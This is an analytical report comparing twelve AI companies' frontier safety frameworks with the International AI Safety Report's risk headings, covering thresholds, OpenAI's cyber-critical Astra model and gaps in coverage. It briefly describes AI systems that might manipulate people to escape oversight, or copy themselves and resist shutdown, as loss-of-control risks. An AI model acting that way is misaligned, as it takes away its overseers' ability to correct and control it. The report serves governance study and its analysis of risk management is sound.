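# Frontier AI safety frameworks compared with the International AI Safety Report's list of risks

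## The Report's three kinds of risk and the companies' safety frameworks

The *International AI Safety Report* (the Report) reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering medical questions. It covers what these systems can do, what harm they might cause and how people can manage the risks. A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company states which severe risks it watches for in its most capable models, and what it will do when a model comes close to posing them.

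The Report and the companies' frameworks cover the same systems but list different risks. The Report has sections on job losses and on people's ability to make up their own minds, while the frameworks mostly deal with weapons, hacking and AI that speeds up AI research. How large the difference looks depends partly on the edition of the Report, because the list was shortened in 2026.

### Who writes the Report

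Governments commissioned the Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 to provide a shared evidence base for decisions about general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the work. An interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), appeared in May 2024 with contributions from 75 experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 with 96 experts, and two shorter Key Updates came out in October and November of that year. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was published in February 2026 with more than 100 experts and covers evidence up to December 2025.

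More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, nominated an advisory panel for the 2026 edition. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writing team had full discretion over the content. Neither full edition recommends specific policies. The Report surveys risks and ways to manage them, so a company that leaves one of those risks out of its framework does not break any rule of the Report.

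The companies had a small role in shaping the text. The Report lists eight of the twelve developers whose frameworks appear below among its industry reviewers: Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. Amazon, Magic, NVIDIA and xAI are not on that list. Reviewers sent comments, which the writers used where they saw fit.

### The three categories

The International AI Safety Report sorts risks by where the harm comes from. *Malicious use* is harm that people cause deliberately with AI, as when a criminal group uses a model to write malicious code. A *malfunction* is harm caused by an AI system failing or behaving unexpectedly, as when a model invents a fact and someone acts on it. *Systemic risks* result from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. One example is falling demand for junior writers, which can't be traced to a single user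 or faulty answer.

The International AI Safety Report treats these categories as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The 2026 edition acknowledges that issues such as bias and privacy are outside its scope. Some harms also belong in more than one category. The Report places manipulation under malicious use, where the obvious examples are fraud and political propaganda. But the same section covers companion apps tuned to hold users' attention, which can foster unintended dependence, and AI systems that might manipulate people to escape oversight, which is a loss-of-control scenario. A company's rule against "manipulation" may therefore address only one of these problems.

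The phrase "systemic risk" is more confusing because the EU AI Act uses it differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Under that definition, a biological attack that a model helped to plan is a systemic risk, whereas the Report classes it as malicious use. OpenAI, for instance, writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it assesses and mitigates systemic risks because this is part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. This is a promise about large-scale harm from a model, though a reader who knows the term from the Report might think it is about jobs. Here, "systemic risk" has the Report's meaning unless the sentence is about EU law.

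### From thirteen headings to eight

Each edition has one heading per risk. The 2024 interim report and the full 2025 edition each had thirteen headings, with small differences in wording. The 2026 edition has eight.

| Category | May 2024 (interim) | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
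| Malicious use | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Malicious use | Dual use science risks | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunction | Product functionality issues | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
| Malfunction | Bias and underrepresentation | Bias | no heading |
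| Malfunction | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic | Labour market risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| Systemic | Global AI divide | Global AI R&D divide | no heading |
| Systemic | Market concentration and single points of failure | Market concentration and single points of failure | no heading |
| Systemic | Environment | Environment | no heading |
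| Systemic | Privacy | Privacy | no heading |
| Systemic | Copyright infringement | Copyright infringement | no heading |
| Systemic | no heading | no heading | Risks to human autonomy |

The International AI Safety Report dropped six headings and added one, human autonomy, which concerns people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Under this heading, the Report discusses evidence that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking. It also covers the habit of trusting a system's output without checking it, and the small share of companion-app users who show signs of growing loneliness.

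Five of the six dropped headings were systemic risks, and labour is the only systemic heading to appear in all three editions. Malicious use kept the same four headings, so its share rose from 4 of 13 to 4 of 8.

In the foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio explains that the team consulted others and then narrowed the Report's scope to "emerging risks", defined as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They expect a careful review of the evidence to be most useful there because uncertainty is greatest. They also chose the narrower scope so that the Report would complement broader assessments, such as the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which cover effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. Governments recognised those effects in the Bletchley Declaration, although they stressed misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity at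 the frontier.

The criterion does not separate the headings cleanly. The 2026 list keeps job losses and overreliance on chatbots, which come from mass adoption at least as much as from the newest model. It drops the environment, although data centres' electricity use grows with the training of frontier models. A footnote on the narrower scope gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the 2025 edition covered, but does not mention market concentration or the gap in AI research between countries. In another foreword to the 2026 edition, India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, still counts "concentration of power" among the subjects under review. None of this makes the 2026 list a bad one, but its omissions are decisions about scope, not findings that the risks have shrunk.

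*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, divides the risks into five areas rather than three: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structural risks, and catastrophic and existential risks. It puts loss of control in the last area, so it sorts risks partly by severity as well as by cause. For damage that may be widespread and hard to reverse, the Conference wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment and to set thresholds in advance. For effects that build up slowly, it prefers sustained monitoring and early adjustment. Companies have built their frameworks largely around thresholds, so the frameworks probably suit sudden harms better than gradual ones.

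### What a framework contains

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023 and has tracked them since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies as they stood in December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards on released models, some form of internal or external oversight, and a way of updating the policy. Eleven address the security of model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model. Nine set capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Nine state conditions for holding back a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. Seven commit to testing that draws out everything a model can do. Thresholds mean little without such testing, because a weak test can make a dangerous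 model look harmless.

Most frameworks work mainly through if-then commitments, in which the company commits to taking a stated measure if a model reaches a stated threshold. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) has a clear example in its rules on cybersecurity.

OpenAI begins with a threat model, an account of how an ability could lead to severe harm. In this case, it worries that one actor with a strong enough model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company derives two thresholds from this threat model, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

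OpenAI tests models during development and before deployment to see whether they have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI promises security controls and safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

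OpenAI had to apply this rule in 2026. On 7 August it determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's response, citing both the evidence on Astra and a recent security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also stopped many other Astra workloads until they could move to more secure environments, while workloads that already met the new requirements continued. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and that its release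 required stronger safeguards.

The threshold therefore had expensive consequences, but it is harder to say whether OpenAI did exactly what Version 2 prescribes. A halt to "further development" sounds like more than a pause in some training runs. But the halt applies only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI judges when it has done so, so even a definite threshold can leave the company considerable discretion over its response.

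### The Seoul commitments and the twelve companies

Anthropic voluntarily published the first framework, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The first international agreement followed in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Four more companies joined later. Each signatory agreed to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe AI risks.

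The companies promised to deal with "severe" risks, and that wording strongly influenced what their frameworks would contain. A company could keep this promise in full without mentioning copyright, for example. The Report's interim version, presented at the same summit, had thirteen headings, but the companies did not promise to work through that list or any list as broad.

Some signatories were slow to keep it at all. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index from early 2025, has twelve published frameworks and six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The twelve remained the standard set for researchers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety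 Frameworks*, assessed twelve frameworks and noted that new legislation increasingly treats such documents as a means of holding companies to account. (Malcolm Murray, the second author, also led a chapter of the 2026 Report, so the two literatures are not wholly independent.)

The table lists the latest version on record of each company's safety framework. The versions for every company except Anthropic and OpenAI come from METR's December 2025 index.

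| Company | Framework | Latest version on record |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, developer of Claude | Responsible Scaling Policy | v3.4, undated (v3.3 is from May 2026) |
| OpenAI, developer of ChatGPT | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, 15 April 2025; still in use in November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.0, current in December 2025 |
| Magic, a start-up building coding models | AGI Readiness Policy | unnumbered, current in December 2025 |
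| Naver, a South Korean internet company | AI Safety Framework | unnumbered, current in December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | unnumbered, current in December 2025 |
| G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi | Frontier AI Safety Framework | unnumbered, current in December 2025 |
| Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for business | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | unnumbered, current in December 2025 |
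| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | unnumbered, current in December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | unnumbered, current in December 2025 |
| xAI, developer of Grok | Risk Management Framework | unnumbered, current in December 2025 |
| NVIDIA, the chipmaker | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | unnumbered, current in December 2025 |

Some of these companies have probably updated their frameworks since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades for AI companies from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are therefore the most likely of the other ten to have newer frameworks in force.

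Anthropic revises its framework most often, so claims about it are of little use without a version number. In December 2025 the current version was v2.2. METR's *Published company policies* lists v3.0 in February 2026, v3.1 and v3.2 in April, v3.3 in May, and v3.4 after that.

OpenAI has kept the same Preparedness Framework since April 2025, but on 28 May 2026 it added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which shares its title with Microsoft's. The new document counts as OpenAI's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and serves as the public summary that the EU's Code of Practice calls for. OpenAI (2026) said in announcing it that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how the company handles the most serious risks, so the older document is still the one to consult for thresholds. In August the company said it would revise the Preparedness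 Framework, but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released in November with its newest models, still applies the same three risk categories. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the ratings: both new models are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, and Astra alone is High for AI self-improvement.

### Covered, named and absent

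A framework can mention a risk without promising anything about it, so this comparison uses three levels instead of a yes or no. A risk is *covered* if the company attaches a threshold or a required measure to it, *named* if the company only mentions it, and *absent* otherwise. The definition of *covered* includes required measures because Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds in December 2025, according to METR, but all three described safeguards. If only thresholds counted, every risk in their frameworks would be classed as merely *named*.

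OpenAI's Version 2 illustrates the levels. It covers biological and chemical weapons, with two thresholds and a set of measures for each. It lists autonomous replication, in which a model would copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown, among its "Research Categories", which OpenAI thinks could contribute to severe harm but does not yet hold to the full rules. The response OpenAI foresees is to promote it to a Tracked Category, the kind that carries thresholds, so autonomous replication is closer to named than to covered. Labour-market effects appear in neither set of categories.

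"Covered" can mean that a company has dealt with only part of what falls under one of the Report's headings. The International AI Safety Report discusses cyberattacks of all sizes, including the ordinary criminal use of AI tools. OpenAI's High threshold starts with models that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model that only helps a fraudster write better malware may fall below that threshold. If it does, the if-then commitment does not apply, though other OpenAI policies may deal with the fraudster.

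The same framework also shows how much an overall score depends on the edition of the Report. Version 2 of the framework has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The first two correspond to headings in the Report, matching 2 of 13 (15%) in the January 2025 edition and 2 of 8 (25%) in the February 2026 edition. These percentages are calculated from the Report's headings and were not published by OpenAI or in the Report.

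The overall percentage rises only because the later edition has fewer risk headings. For malicious use, the count is 2 of 4 in both editions, because the later edition kept all four headings. For systemic risks, it is 0 of 6 in the earlier edition and 0 of 2 in the later one. Counts within a category are therefore more stable than an overall percentage, and they also show where the gaps are.

AI self-improvement, the third Tracked Category, has no heading in either edition. It is not counted under loss of control here because OpenAI's Critical threshold for it measures how much a model speeds up AI research, not whether the model has escaped human control. One could argue for counting it, since OpenAI gives the difficulty of "maintaining human control of the AI system itself" as one reason for that threshold. That would raise the score to 3 of 13 (23%) or 3 of 8 (38%), and the score would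 still depend heavily on the edition. The International AI Safety Report discusses AI that speeds up AI research as one way progress could accelerate dramatically before 2030, but it does so under future capabilities and does not list it among the eight risks.

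## What the Report itself says about the frameworks

The Report describes both the risks of general-purpose AI and the companies' frameworks, but the 2026 edition does not compare the two. Its table of the risks in each of the twelve frameworks allows a rough comparison, though parts of the table were out of date almost immediately and it does not follow one clear rule about what to include.

### The three documents of 2025

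Writing on the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024. Probably no more than five companies had a framework by then, since the number more than doubled in 2025 to at least twelve. The edition's third chapter, "Technical approaches to risk management", has headings on training more trustworthy models, monitoring and privacy, but none on company policies.

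*International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, October 2025) has no section on frameworks either, but it describes three companies using them to add safeguards to new models as a precaution. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3, which tightens security against theft of the model and limits its use for weapons development. The company had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could not rule out that more testing would show this. OpenAI applied its "High capability" safeguards to GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent without definitive evidence that either system could help a novice make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because it took the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as an early warning sign.

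These cases suggest that a framework can change what a company does before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous. All three concern weapons, though. The same update has a section on AI companions that covers worries about emotional dependence and reported cases of self-harm but mentions no comparable safeguards. The evidence also comes from the companies themselves. Bengio and colleagues mark a reference with an asterisk if an AI company published it or if company staff make up at least half of a preprint's authors, and every reference behind the three cases has an asterisk.

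A month later, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) included a section on frameworks. It reported that at least twelve companies had published or announced a framework, and named them in a footnote. METR's index had reached the same total in early 2025, so the growth seems to have come at the start of the year and then stopped.

That count is easy to misread. In *Second key update* (2025), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources writes that twelve companies published frameworks in 2025. But Anthropic published its first in 2023, and the update itself places only "over half" of the announcements in 2025. The 2026 edition says more safely that twelve companies "published or updated" frameworks in 2025.

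According to the November update, the frameworks focus mainly on CBRN risks, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour by AI models, though some developers consider other risks too. More fundamentally, Bengio and colleagues write that companies lack clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable, linking a model's abilities to that risk, and choosing safeguards to match. Many frameworks do not connect an ability to its likely effect in the world, so their risk thresholds are often implicit. A reader can infer from the promised response that the company thinks a model is dangerous, but the company has not based the threshold on measured harm.

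Suppose a company promises tighter access controls once a model can help a novice make a pathogen. The promise is definite and may well be sensible, but the company has not estimated how many more attacks such a model would lead to, or how many people they would kill. Without such an estimate, nobody can use the framework to show that the risks it leaves out are smaller than the risks it includes.

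The update also gives reasons to doubt that companies will keep their promises. It cites a 2025 study by Wang, Huang and colleagues of how well AI companies kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. The companies did best on measures such as watermarking, which help people trace AI-generated content, and worst on securing model weights. By METR's count, eleven of the twelve frameworks also address the security of weights. Bengio and colleagues add that even leading firms with frameworks often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. Such a firm could have an incident and not learn from it that a threshold was in the wrong place.

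Only a few studies support these statements. The update cites the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, for the focus on CBRN, cyber and autonomous behaviour. It cites a 2025 set of company grades from the Future of Life Institute and a paper by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues for the implicit thresholds. Malcolm Murray, one of the update's writers, co-wrote that paper, and Ben Bucknall, another of its writers, co-wrote the study the update cites on additional risks. Experts in a small field often cite their own work, and the criticism may be right, but the update doesn't independently confirm what those studies found.

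### The twelve frameworks in the 2026 edition

The February 2026 edition has the fullest account of the frameworks. Bengio and colleagues summarise each company's framework in a table, with one column for "covered risks" and another for risk levels and safeguards. The version below lists the same risks in fewer words.

| Company and version listed in February 2026 | Risks listed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
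| Anthropic, version 2.2 | CBRN weapons; autonomous AI research and development (R&D); cyber operations (under assessment) |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning R&D; misalignment |
| Meta, version 1.1 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological risks |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; automated AI R&D |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy, including AI R&D |
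| NVIDIA | Cyber offence; CBRN; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale |
| Cohere | Malicious use, such as malware and child sexual exploitation; harm in ordinary use, such as illegal discrimination and insecure code |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
| Magic | Cyber offence; automated AI R&D; autonomous replication and adaptation; biological weapons assistance |
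| Naver | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons |
| G42 | Biological threats; offensive cybersecurity; autonomous operation and advanced manipulation |

The Report's table uses "covered" more loosely than this comparison, which requires a framework to set a threshold or require a measure for the risk. The table lists cyber operations for Anthropic, even though the company was still assessing that risk. It does not list autonomous replication for OpenAI, although OpenAI includes it among its Research Categories and the Report's text mentions new sections on the subject in the 2025 updates. The table seems to treat these two similar cases differently.

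The table also leaves out companies that signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework, and developers that never signed. Its caption describes the frameworks as the first set from "a subset" of the developers that signed.

Sorting the entries under the Report's eight headings takes some judgement, but it shows roughly where the frameworks and the Report overlap. The counts below are calculated from the Report's table but do not appear in it.

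| Heading in the 2026 edition | Frameworks, out of 12 | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | 1 | Cohere, for child sexual exploitation |
| Influence and manipulation | 3 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, G42 |
| Cyberattacks | 11 | All except Naver |
| Biological and chemical risks | 11 | All except Cohere |
| Reliability challenges | 1 | Cohere, for insecure code |
| Loss of control | 6 | xAI and Naver by name; Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Magic and G42 through related entries |
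| Labour market impacts | 0 | None |
| Risks to human autonomy | 0 | None |

The count of six companies for loss of control is the least certain. Only xAI and Naver use the phrase, while the other four list misalignment, autonomous replication or autonomous operation. Including OpenAI's Research Categories would raise the count to seven. Six frameworks list AI that does AI research, which has no heading in the Report. Two companies list discrimination, which has had no heading in the Report since 2026.

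### "Similar risks" and "substantially" different scope

The International AI Safety Report describes the frameworks in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the caption to its table, it describes frameworks that "cover similar risks (with slight variations)". About a page later, it concludes that the frameworks "vary substantially in scope, thresholds, and enforceability".

The caption is accurate about weapons and hacking, which eleven of the twelve companies list in some form, but misleading about the other risks, none of which appears in more than half of the rows on the count above. Naver and Cohere both list misuse, but Naver's example is biochemical weapons, while Cohere's are malware and child sexual exploitation. Cohere's framework also covers harm from ordinary use of its models, which makes it a different kind of policy from Meta's, which lists two catastrophic risks. The conclusion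 in the text is a better guide than the caption to which of the Report's risks the frameworks leave out.

Companies also differ in what they promise to do, even when they use the same name for a risk level. Under version 1.1 of its framework, Meta does not release a model at the "High" level and stops development at "Critical". OpenAI's version 2 requires security controls and safeguards at "High". Microsoft requires further review and mitigations at both "High" and "Critical". Anthropic's version 2.2 did not yet define the levels above AI Safety Level 3. NVIDIA gives models a risk score from one to five, and a model with the highest score needs a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee. The example given is NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee.

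So two companies can list the same risk and make promises of very different strength. A count like the one above gives Microsoft's review the same weight as Meta's refusal to release.

According to the text of the 2026 edition, companies also differ in how often they test and how much margin they leave between the level that triggers a warning and the level they consider dangerous. Some would delete a model's weights in a serious case, while others would only pause.

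### Missing risks and uncertain effects

Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks concentrate on a subset of risks, and that some prominent ones, "such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery, receive less emphasis". This is the closest they come to saying what the frameworks lack, and it understates the gap, since neither risk appears in any of the twelve rows of their table. The most similar entry is Cohere's on child sexual exploitation, which does not cover sexual images of adults made without their consent.

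The two examples also leave out the Report's entire systemic category. Labour and human autonomy, the headings in that category, are just as absent from the table, but the Report does not mention them at this point. It does mention unlawful surveillance, which has no heading in the 2026 edition. Its other example, non-consensual intimate imagery, belongs under the first heading, on AI-generated content and criminal activity. The Report describes this harm as well documented, though systematic data on how common it is remain limited.

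A company that leaves a risk out of its framework may still address it elsewhere. Many developers also publish acceptable use policies, which set out what customers may not do with a model, and the 2026 edition describes these as common practice. A company may well ban fake nude images in such a policy. Judging by the table, though, it has not promised to test its most capable models for that risk or to hold back a release because of it.

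The Report also objects that the frameworks, unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power, typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Magic and xAI both use scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. But a benchmark score measures ability, whereas a risk threshold would limit the harm itself, for example by requiring that the yearly chance of an accident killing more than a hundred people stay below one in a million. Nothing in the table resembles such a rule. This is the November update's complaint about implicit thresholds in another form, and it applies to the companies that use figures as well as to those that use only words.

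Nobody outside the companies can easily tell whether they follow their own rules. The International AI Safety Report gives three reasons why there are few external assessments: most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and there are no standardised external audits. There is also no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. The company sets the threshold, runs the test, and decides whether the result is good enough. Under a voluntary framework, it can usually choose whether to involve outside experts at any of these stages.

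The International AI Safety Report calls the frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies now use, but says they do not fully match international standards for risk management. It considers their effectiveness uncertain and expects the results to depend on how well and how far companies carry them out. *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, an AAP press release from the previous November, had described their effectiveness in much the same way.

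"Uncertain" should be read literally, because the Report has not found that the frameworks fail. The precautionary releases of 2025 are some evidence that the frameworks affect companies' decisions, but showing that a company added safeguards does not show that they prevented harm. For instance, a lack of biological attacks after the release of Claude Opus 4 would prove very little, because such attacks were already rare.

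### How far the Report is evidence about companies

The table went out of date almost immediately. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy in February 2026, the month the Report appeared, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have probably revised theirs since. OpenAI's row stayed accurate for longer, because the company was still using version 2 in November. The counts above therefore describe the end of 2025. Bengio had already acknowledged in the foreword to the First Key Update that a yearly report could not keep up with a field that can change greatly within months or even weeks.

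No newer account seems to have followed the February edition. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources still counted only the two Key Updates of 2025 when it revised its page in June 2026. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November, cites the February edition with an access date of 21 October.

Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published preliminary findings in seven areas on 1 July 2026. The areas include economic effects, human rights and democracy, and a group made up of flourishing, autonomy and child safety. They cover more than the Report's eight headings, including several subjects that the frameworks omit. The findings belong to a separate series and do not update the Report's table, though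 they could be mistaken for an update because Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

Six of the twelve companies also reviewed drafts of the January 2025 edition, and Naver and OpenAI brought the number to eight for 2026. Reviewing lets a company correct errors about its own policy, and also lets it argue for gentler wording. The lists of reviewers contain only names, so readers cannot tell who commented on which passage. The criticisms of thresholds, audits and effectiveness were still published, which suggests that the companies had no veto. It is harder to know whether a phrase like "less emphasis" was originally stronger.

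The Report is good evidence of which frameworks existed at a given date and roughly what they contained, because a simple mistake about a public document is unlikely to survive review by so many experts. It is much weaker evidence of how companies behave, because it summarises existing research, and there is none where no outsider has examined a company's conduct. The Report's own list of evidence gaps includes how far companies keep their voluntary commitments, what hinders them, and how the frameworks fit into the rest of their risk management.

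The Report is not enough to determine how firmly a company has committed itself on a particular risk, either. A few words in a table are too little to tell a threshold that would stop a release from a passing mention, and the omission of OpenAI's Research Categories shows that even a careful summary can leave out something relevant. But the frameworks are public, so readers can check their wording directly.

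## Malicious use in the framework texts

The frameworks describe malicious use more precisely than the Report's table does, and for three companies they are also more recent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, the latest on record, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. OpenAI's newest document is the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. For the other nine companies, the table below relies on METR's comparison of December 2025, which lists the dangers each company plans for and quotes some of the thresholds.

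METR's lists are short, so "absent" is less certain for those nine. For example, if a company treated large-scale fraud as a kind of cyberattack, METR's list would show only cybersecurity.

| Company and version | AI-generated content and crime | Influence and manipulation | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) and Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | absent | named | covered | covered |
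| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | absent | absent | absent here, covered in a separate document | covered |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | absent | covered (exploratory) | covered | covered |
| Meta (December 2025) | absent | absent | covered | covered |
| Microsoft (December 2025) | absent | absent | covered | covered |
| Amazon (December 2025) | absent | absent | covered | covered |
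| xAI (December 2025) | absent | absent | covered | covered |
| Magic (December 2025) | absent | absent | covered | covered |
| G42 (December 2025) | absent | named | covered | covered |
| NVIDIA (December 2025) | absent | covered (general measure) | covered (general measure) | covered (general measure) |
| Naver (December 2025) | absent | absent | absent | covered (general measure) |
| Cohere (December 2025) | covered (general measure) | absent | covered (general measure) | absent |

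"General measure" means the company describes safeguards for the risks it lists but does not tie those safeguards to a level of ability. The counts for weapons, cyberattacks and crime match those from the Report's table if Anthropic's separate document is included, but only two companies cover manipulation, compared with three in the table.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The thresholds for biological weapons differ in whom the model has to help and how much of the process, from making a weapon to using it, that help has to cover. OpenAI sets its High threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) create known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's lower threshold is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and deploy them.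 Microsoft's High level, as METR quotes it, applies when a model meaningfully helps either someone with a science education develop and deliver a known weapon or an expert with a doctorate develop and deliver a new one.

Suppose a model could coach a biology student through growing a known pathogen but could not help spread it. OpenAI would probably have to rate that model High, because the student could create the threat. The model might not meet Anthropic's and Microsoft's thresholds, which include deployment or delivery. The companies may not read their wording this strictly, but if they did, they could reach different verdicts on the same model.

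Google DeepMind defines its threshold by harm and resources rather than skill. A model reaches it by giving "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause additional expected harm at "severe scale". This wording covers an expert with little money, who would not be a novice in OpenAI's sense. But Google DeepMind then has to estimate the additional harm, and it gives no figure for "severe".

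Each company also needs a baseline, because the danger a model adds depends on what people could do without it. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Fixed baselines like these matter because if a company compared each new model with the previous month's chatbots, every release might look like a small step and no model would ever cross the risk threshold.

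OpenAI and Anthropic each also have a higher threshold. OpenAI's Critical level describes a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help once someone connects it to the right equipment. Anthropic's higher threshold describes a model that can replace the scarce specialists on whom such work now depends, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide. With it, a team with millions of dollars could design and release a weapon with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19's. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework instead adds a "Tracked Capability Level" below the main threshold, for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm.

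The frameworks set quite different requirements for a model that crosses one of these thresholds. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model it rates High. It can argue that malicious users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model, that monitoring would stop them before they did unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. Google DeepMind must test its safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It releases the model outside the company only after an internal governance body agrees.

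Anthropic's promise is harder to interpret because, since February 2026, its policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic commits to at least its "ASL-3" protections at both weapons thresholds, whatever competitors do. These protections include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous exchanges), access controls and security controls. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic recommends stricter security across the industry, roughly at level 4 on the scale that the research organisation RAND devised for protecting model weights. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

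The fixed baselines exclude competitors' models from the decision on whether a model is dangerous, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind too can consider those models when deciding how much protection is enough. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind treats the existence of similar models with weak protections as a reason to think that its own release adds little risk.

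### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's High threshold for cyber risk covers either a complete operation or only the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Google DeepMind's threshold is "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale, but it does not specify the attacker or the step of the attack. G42's threshold is met when a model's abilities "could facilitate cybersecurity threats". Taken literally, that describes almost any competent coding model, so G42 must be relying on judgement it has not written down.

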